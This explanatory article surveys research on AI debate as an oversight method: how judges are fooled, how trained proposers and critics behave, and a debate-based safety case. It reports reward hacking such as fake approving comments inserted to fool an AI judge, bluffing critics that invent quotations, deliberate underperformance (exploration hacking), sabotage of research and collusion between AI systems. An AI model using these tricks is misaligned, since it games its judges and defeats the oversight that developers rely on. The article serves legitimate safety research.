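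The gain of nearly 20 points is partly due to voting, since the same people improved by only 13 points as individuals. Most of them were probably wrong before the debate, so voting made the groups less accurate than their members at first and more accurate afterwards. It is fairer to compare final scores. Individuals in the three experiments that supplied the groups were right about 59% of the time after the debate, so voting added roughly 4 to 7 points.

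Discussing a debate with other people did not improve accuracy. In one of those experiments, 127 people read a debate, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63%, although this gain could have been due to chance. They then discussed the debate in small online groups for three to ten minutes, after which their accuracy was 62%.

Discussion sometimes made AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority, and those who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong. Panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five different models improved from 58% to 64% by discussing the debate, while panels of seven copies of one model didn't improve. The different models also had different personalities, though, so it's unclear which kind of variety helped. The team didn't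 test voting with mixed panels.

Juries do little to correct a bias that all their members share. Suppose each judge is normally right 55% of the time, and rhetoric on the false side reduces this to 46.4%, the same 8.6-point shift that Liu and colleagues measured. A jury of 101 independent voters would then be right about 23% of the time instead of about 84%. In this case a larger jury makes the manipulation more effective. Developers would need judges who fall for different tricks, and would have to find out which tricks work on which judges.

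Counting confident votes more heavily also carries a risk, because it would give debaters in training a reason to make judges feel sure. Confident judges were more accurate in the technology experiment, where those who reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. But a single adviser made people much more confident without making them more accurate.

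### Choosing and training judges

Some people may be better judges than others. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with the amateurs in Philip Tetlock's forecasting research who predicted world events better than many professionals. Those forecasters stayed accurate for years and improved with practice. A short course in probability also helped ordinary forecasters for a year or more. AISI lists many related questions as open, including whether more time to reflect would help judges and whether people can learn how much time a decision needs.

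The detective experiment hints that it might help to teach judges to recognize manipulative techniques. Only 30% of the judges could say which side had used one. Of those, 48% had voted for that side, compared with 63% of the others. However, the judges answered this question after giving their verdict, and people who have just voted against a side may be more willing to call it manipulative.

Among the 242 judges who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while those who relied on other things, such as motive or opportunity, were right 46% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists that ask about the evidence, the logic and the replies before a judge decides, as legal scholars have proposed for courts, but they didn't test any. A checklist might make every judge look at the physical evidence, but the judges who focused on it may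 have been right more often because it happened to settle the easier stories.

Researchers can test such training only on questions with known answers, but developers need judges for questions whose answers nobody knows. Superjudges would be useful only if their skill carries over to unfamiliar subjects. Irving and Askell thought it might, because the ability to evaluate an argument could transfer between subjects even when expert knowledge doesn't.

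## Training AI systems to win debates

Nearly all the experiments on judges used debaters that weren't trained on the verdicts, so the experiments couldn't test the premise that training leads debaters to argue honestly. Researchers have now trained models with the verdict as the reward. After training, proposers give more correct answers, but critics learn to exaggerate and bluff. Researchers disagree about how much that matters.

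### Why a reward puts more pressure on the judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) distinguishes how biased an AI judge is from what happens when a training process starts to optimise against it. A modest bias can be harmless when the judge only gives advice, but ruinous when its judgements are used as rewards.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 39% contain ordinary mistakes, and 1% are wrong but include a phrase that always convinces the judge. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the ordinary mistakes. As an adviser, the judge is right 85% of the time. Now suppose its verdicts are used as the training reward, and each round makes every kind of answer more common in proportion to how often the judge accepts it.

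| Rounds of training | Right answers | Answers the judge accepts | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 63% | 85% |
| 4 | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| 20 | 88% | 91% | 79% |
| 40 | 47% | 95% | 42% |

The judge stays the same throughout training. At first, the model improves a great deal as training removes its ordinary mistakes. Then it gradually replaces right answers with the phrase, because the judge accepts the phrase slightly more often. A developer who saw only the acceptance rate would think the model was still getting better.

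A model can fool an AI judge without using a special phrase. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained models on school mathematics and found AI judges easy to exploit, and the answers that fooled them were ordinary wrong solutions. A judge may also have weaknesses that a model never finds during training, so *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests which of a judge's known flaws a model learns to exploit when trained against it.

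### The first trained debaters

A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not significantly improve judge accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first success a year later. The debaters were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and argued over stories that the judge couldn't see. During training, the model wrote two versions of each speech, continued the debate from both, and learned to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the side the speech argued for.

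Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. A lone adviser trained in a similar way became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as they had before training, while the adviser quoted less and mostly repeated itself. Debaters that won with the judge used in training also tended to win with a different judge (a correlation of 0.98). For advisers the correlation was only 0.51, apparently because they had learned what worked on one particular judge.

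These debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether training makes a model choose right answers in the first place.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment in which the proposer chose its own answer. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both proposer and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the team left unchanged. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition, and the judge could solve about 67% of them by itself. The proposer started slightly below that rate but soon exceeded it.

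The proposer wrote a solution, the critic wrote a short critique, and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. The judge gave eight verdicts on each debate, and each debater's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. If six favoured the proposer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both debaters could reason privately before writing. The team knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

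For comparison, the team trained two other proposers. One had the same judge but no critic, and the other was rewarded based on direct checks of its answers. The second proposer's results give a rough estimate of what training with a perfect judge could achieve.

Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, as in the example of the convincing phrase. With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly and then stayed near its peak. On problems held back from training, peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with direct checking. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with direct checking.

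A gain of 2 points is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy didn't fall afterwards. Developers who need an AI judge usually don't know the right answers, so they can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The team measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts are always right and about 0 if they are unrelated to the truth. Judge hacking shows up more clearly in this coefficient than in accuracy. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 90% and its coefficient is 0.73. If it later accepts 74 right answers and 20 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 79%, but its coefficient falls to 0.34. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and took much longer to fall with one.

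### What the proposer learned without an opponent

The proposer trained without a critic learned to add fake comments to its solutions, approving them as if the judge or a critic had written them. About 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and later nearly all did. The judge's written explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

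In one of the problems, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types the top letter when there is time. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch, given that letter 8 has already been typed. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, so it counted only the possible sets of letters left from the first seven, which gave 2⁷, or 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after lunch when part of the pile is gone. If k of the first seven letters are left, there is one order without letter 9 and k + 1 orders with it. Adding these up over all 128 sets gives the correct answer, 704. The proposer added remarks such as "Easy win" to its wrong answer, along with imaginary comments from a critic who could find no flaws. The judge repeated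 the argument and accepted it.

A critic could have ended this by asking about letter 9. In a debate about a different problem, the proposer found a lower bound for a sum and assumed that the sum could reach it. The critic pointed out that if it did, an equation that needed three positive solutions would have only one real solution. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the answer.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

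The critics had word limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, and lost reward for going over. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques got longer and longer, and the critic won almost every debate because the judge favoured long texts. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's accuracy collapsed. They think that debate training probably produces judge hacking unless the rules restrain the players.

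The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes. It can choose whichever objection suits that solution, while the proposer has to prepare for all of them. A word limit reduces this advantage but may also leave the critic too little space to explain a subtle mistake. Tournament debates have time limits for similar reasons. Peer review mostly avoids the problem because referees can write as much as they need.

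Even with the limit, training didn't make the critic honest. Early on it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did. Its instructions were to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, but it received no reward for doing so. A version instructed to attack every solution ended up behaving the same way. Some critiques identified genuine gaps, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. In the schools example, such a critic would say a school was missing even if the data were complete, and the judge would have to open the file to check.

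Kenton and colleagues don't expect the critic to be honest. They compare it to a defence lawyer who makes the best case available whatever the facts. In deployment, developers would use only the proposer's first answer, so a lying critic does no harm as long as the proposer learns to be right. This aim is weaker than the original premise that training makes honesty the best strategy for both sides. The judge also still has to deal with the critic's lies. The team was not satisfied with critiques that relied on capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws.

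The team also tested whether training could overcome bad instructions. It told the proposer to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes. Accuracy started much lower but reached a similar peak, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. When the team told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, the critic invented errors throughout training. The judge believed many of them, but the proposer's accuracy still rose. Such instructions produce a mild form of misalignment, and a model that had acquired a hidden aim during earlier training might behave differently.

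### How far the result can be trusted

The comparison uses three runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with direct checking. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

Debate training also used a learning rate four times lower to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower training may therefore explain some of the delay in judge hacking. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through the debate runs and stayed level.

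Two other attempts to help the judge made things worse. Asking it to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and eventually led to more severe hacking.

The judge also limited what an honest critic could achieve. Critics learned to classify solutions well when the team rewarded them for correct classifications, but they improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent to provide a useful training signal.

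### A critic that learned to mislead the judge

Judge hacking was worse in a concurrent experiment of similar design by Wells et al. (2026), which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and the main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. With that judge, the proposer's accuracy rose more in debate than without a critic, but less than with direct checking. Meanwhile, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

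The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, it agreed with the proposer and then called the solution incorrect in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same trend appeared later with a stronger judge.

A proposer can improve while the judge gets worse, because training compares the rewards for different answers. The judge only has to accept right answers somewhat more often than wrong ones. If it accepts 20% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, it rejects most right answers, but a right answer still gets four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. If the critic becomes so effective that the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, training no longer favors right answers.

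Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the easier problems in Wells's experiment. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of them, and they think this is why Wells's team had to handicap it by limiting how much it could write before answering. Kenton's model still had to learn both to solve problems and to find mistakes. Wells's critics could also write several hundred words and always spoke last, while Kenton's had to stay within 150 words. Wells's main results come from a single run of each method, so some of the difference could be chance.

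### Choosing the best of many attempts

Training runs are expensive, so researchers at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies scalable oversight, looked for a cheaper way to predict what training would do. For each question in their 2026 study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. Weaker models acted as judges.

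The researchers then imitated training by calculating what would happen if they drew n solutions at random and kept the one the judge liked best. If the judge ranks N solutions from worst to best, the one at rank r is kept with probability (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being kept, compared with 2% for a single draw. Increasing n therefore has an effect a little like more training. They could select critiques in the same way, keeping the ones that most lowered the judge's opinion of the solution.

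The main test used 28 difficult questions from programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. On the programming questions, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. But selecting the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones made no significant difference. One of the researchers later found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique usually added little.

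This is awkward for the main argument for debate, which relies on an opponent getting better at finding faults. It also conflicts with Google's preliminary runs, in which a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. The results may differ because selection treats each question separately, whereas in training a trick that works on one question can spread to all of them. A proposer may then gradually learn to get past a critic that never changes. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence that tricks spread easily. Rewards from a judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from direct checking, perhaps because the judge makes the same mistakes everywhere while each problem needs its own mathematics.

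Arcadia's researchers say their test could have missed a small benefit from stronger critics, which harder questions or more selection might reveal. Their judges also had to answer with a single word, without reasoning first, but the main conclusions held when one judge could reason about the programming questions.

Selecting for persuasion can favour a critique that contains a wrong calculation, as one example shows. A program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two tips, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6 and reported no error, and the judge thought the solution 59% likely to be right. A stronger critique gave 4 and called the formula wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true average is 5: one move to the first tip, one move back, and three more on average to reach the other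 tip. The stronger critique was therefore right that the formula was wrong, but its own calculation was also wrong, and the judge evidently didn't check it.

| | Problems | Debaters | Main judge | How the debaters improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates* | Stories hidden from the judge | Llama 3 8B | A specially trained GPT-4 Turbo | Training on preferred speeches |
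| Kenton and colleagues | Hard competition mathematics | A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Reinforcement learning |
| Wells et al. | Easier competition mathematics | Qwen3-30B | Llama 3.1 8B | Reinforcement learning |
| Arcadia Alignment | Programming, puzzles and formal proofs | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mainly Qwen3.6-35B | Selection among many attempts |

### When a rebuttal helps

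In tests without training, Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts, but they warned that rebuttals might still be useful in training. Google's experiment supports this warning only for a weak judge, since the normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal. To weaken the judge, the team prevented it from reasoning privately and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems alone. This judge did worst without a critic, better with one, and best when the proposer could also answer the critique. With that rebuttal, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

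Training alone therefore can't explain why rebuttals helped, because the judge also had to be weak enough to need them. But training probably contributed by changing what the critic wrote. Elasky's critics were free to agree and mostly tried to be accurate, so their critiques needed little correction. Google's trained critics often bluffed when the judge was weak, inventing quotations or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. A rebuttal lets the proposer say that a quotation doesn't exist, which even a weak judge can check.

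The rebuttals were flawed too. The proposer learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without a rebuttal. In Arcadia's selection test, rebuttals improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs, where giving the proposer more time to think helped more than a debate. An extra round seems useful when it lets a judge check something it would otherwise have to take on trust.

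### A safety case built on debate

A developer would need a safety case to show that a system is safe, because more accurate answers to mathematics problems don't show this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Four researchers at UK AISI sketched one in 2025.

They imagined an AI system doing research inside an AI company. It works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre. The main worry is that the system might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results. The argument makes four claims:

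1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the system gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the company uses the system.
4. The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

Google's experiment offers limited evidence for the first claim. The team matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later stages of training. At first the newer versions did better, but after about 40% of the run neither side improved consistently, and they didn't cycle through the same strategies. Training seems to have settled, but it might have settled on poor strategies because a debater never tried better ones. This could happen by accident or on purpose, which is called exploration hacking.

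The sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that neither debater is passing up large rewards. It leaves open how to get that evidence. One idea is to hold the proposer fixed and train the critic further. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, the proposer was probably already playing well. A study covered in The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* suggests that training on a weaker model's examples before reinforcement learning can recover much of the ability a model is hiding.

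The second claim depends on the rules and the judge. The debate has to reach the same result as an impossibly long process in which judges consider every argument and every reply. For this to happen, the protocol must avoid obfuscated arguments, the conclusions must hold up despite small errors, and the human judgements must be free of serious bias. Because an AI model would stand in for the human judges most of the time, it would also have to predict their judgements accurately and not collude with the debaters.

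No experiment has come close to showing all this. Google's best debate-trained proposer still got about a quarter of its problems wrong. Many of these errors came from lack of ability, since the error rate was almost 23% even with direct checking. But the sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, so these errors would count as dishonest.

To support the third claim, the company would keep running debates on the system's answers and retraining it while it was in use. The fourth claim is that the damage done before retraining catches up would be limited. The researchers call a setting "low-stakes" if the worst harm from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions between updates, is small. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions during a session and at most 1% of them are wrong. It can then take at most ten harmful actions, so the company would have to show that successful sabotage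 needs more than ten. The researchers cautiously assume that the system could coordinate its errors to do as much damage as possible. The argument would fail if the system could continue a plan after a reset, or if a single action could cause a disaster.

The company would also hold several debates about each finished paper and use the paper only if it passed them all. This would catch errors that a judge misses by chance, but not errors that it misses every time. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza et al., 2026) found that debate gave an AI judge little or no help in spotting sabotaged research.

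Kenton and colleagues add that two systems that are already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They hope to avoid this by starting with a model that doesn't collude and training it so that it has nothing to gain from colluding. Their main safety concern is that judge hacking can spread to other behavior. A coding model that earns rewards by altering its tests might learn more generally that the ends justify the means. Debate could help if the critic exposes the cheating before training reinforces it.

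One piece that the sketch lacked in 2025 was a protocol designed to avoid obfuscated arguments, which prover-estimator debate has since supplied. The exploration guarantee and reliable human input are still missing, and the sketch does not cover questions that involve value judgements.

### Use by AI companies

Google DeepMind presents debate training as research and does not say in its account of the experiment that it uses the method for the models it releases. Its researchers expect companies to use current AI systems to judge the training of the next generation, because people can't read millions of words of an AI agent's work quickly enough. They see debate as a way to make those judgements more reliable, with people designing the rules and auditing the results.

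Debate training needs more steps than training without a critic, and the proposer and critic may interfere with each other's learning because they are the same model. Giving each role its own model would double the memory required. A company might accept these drawbacks for work such as open-ended research, where nobody can check the answers directly. The experiments so far have used problems with known answers, but Kenton and colleagues plan to try less clear-cut tasks next, using a more powerful AI judge in place of known answers.
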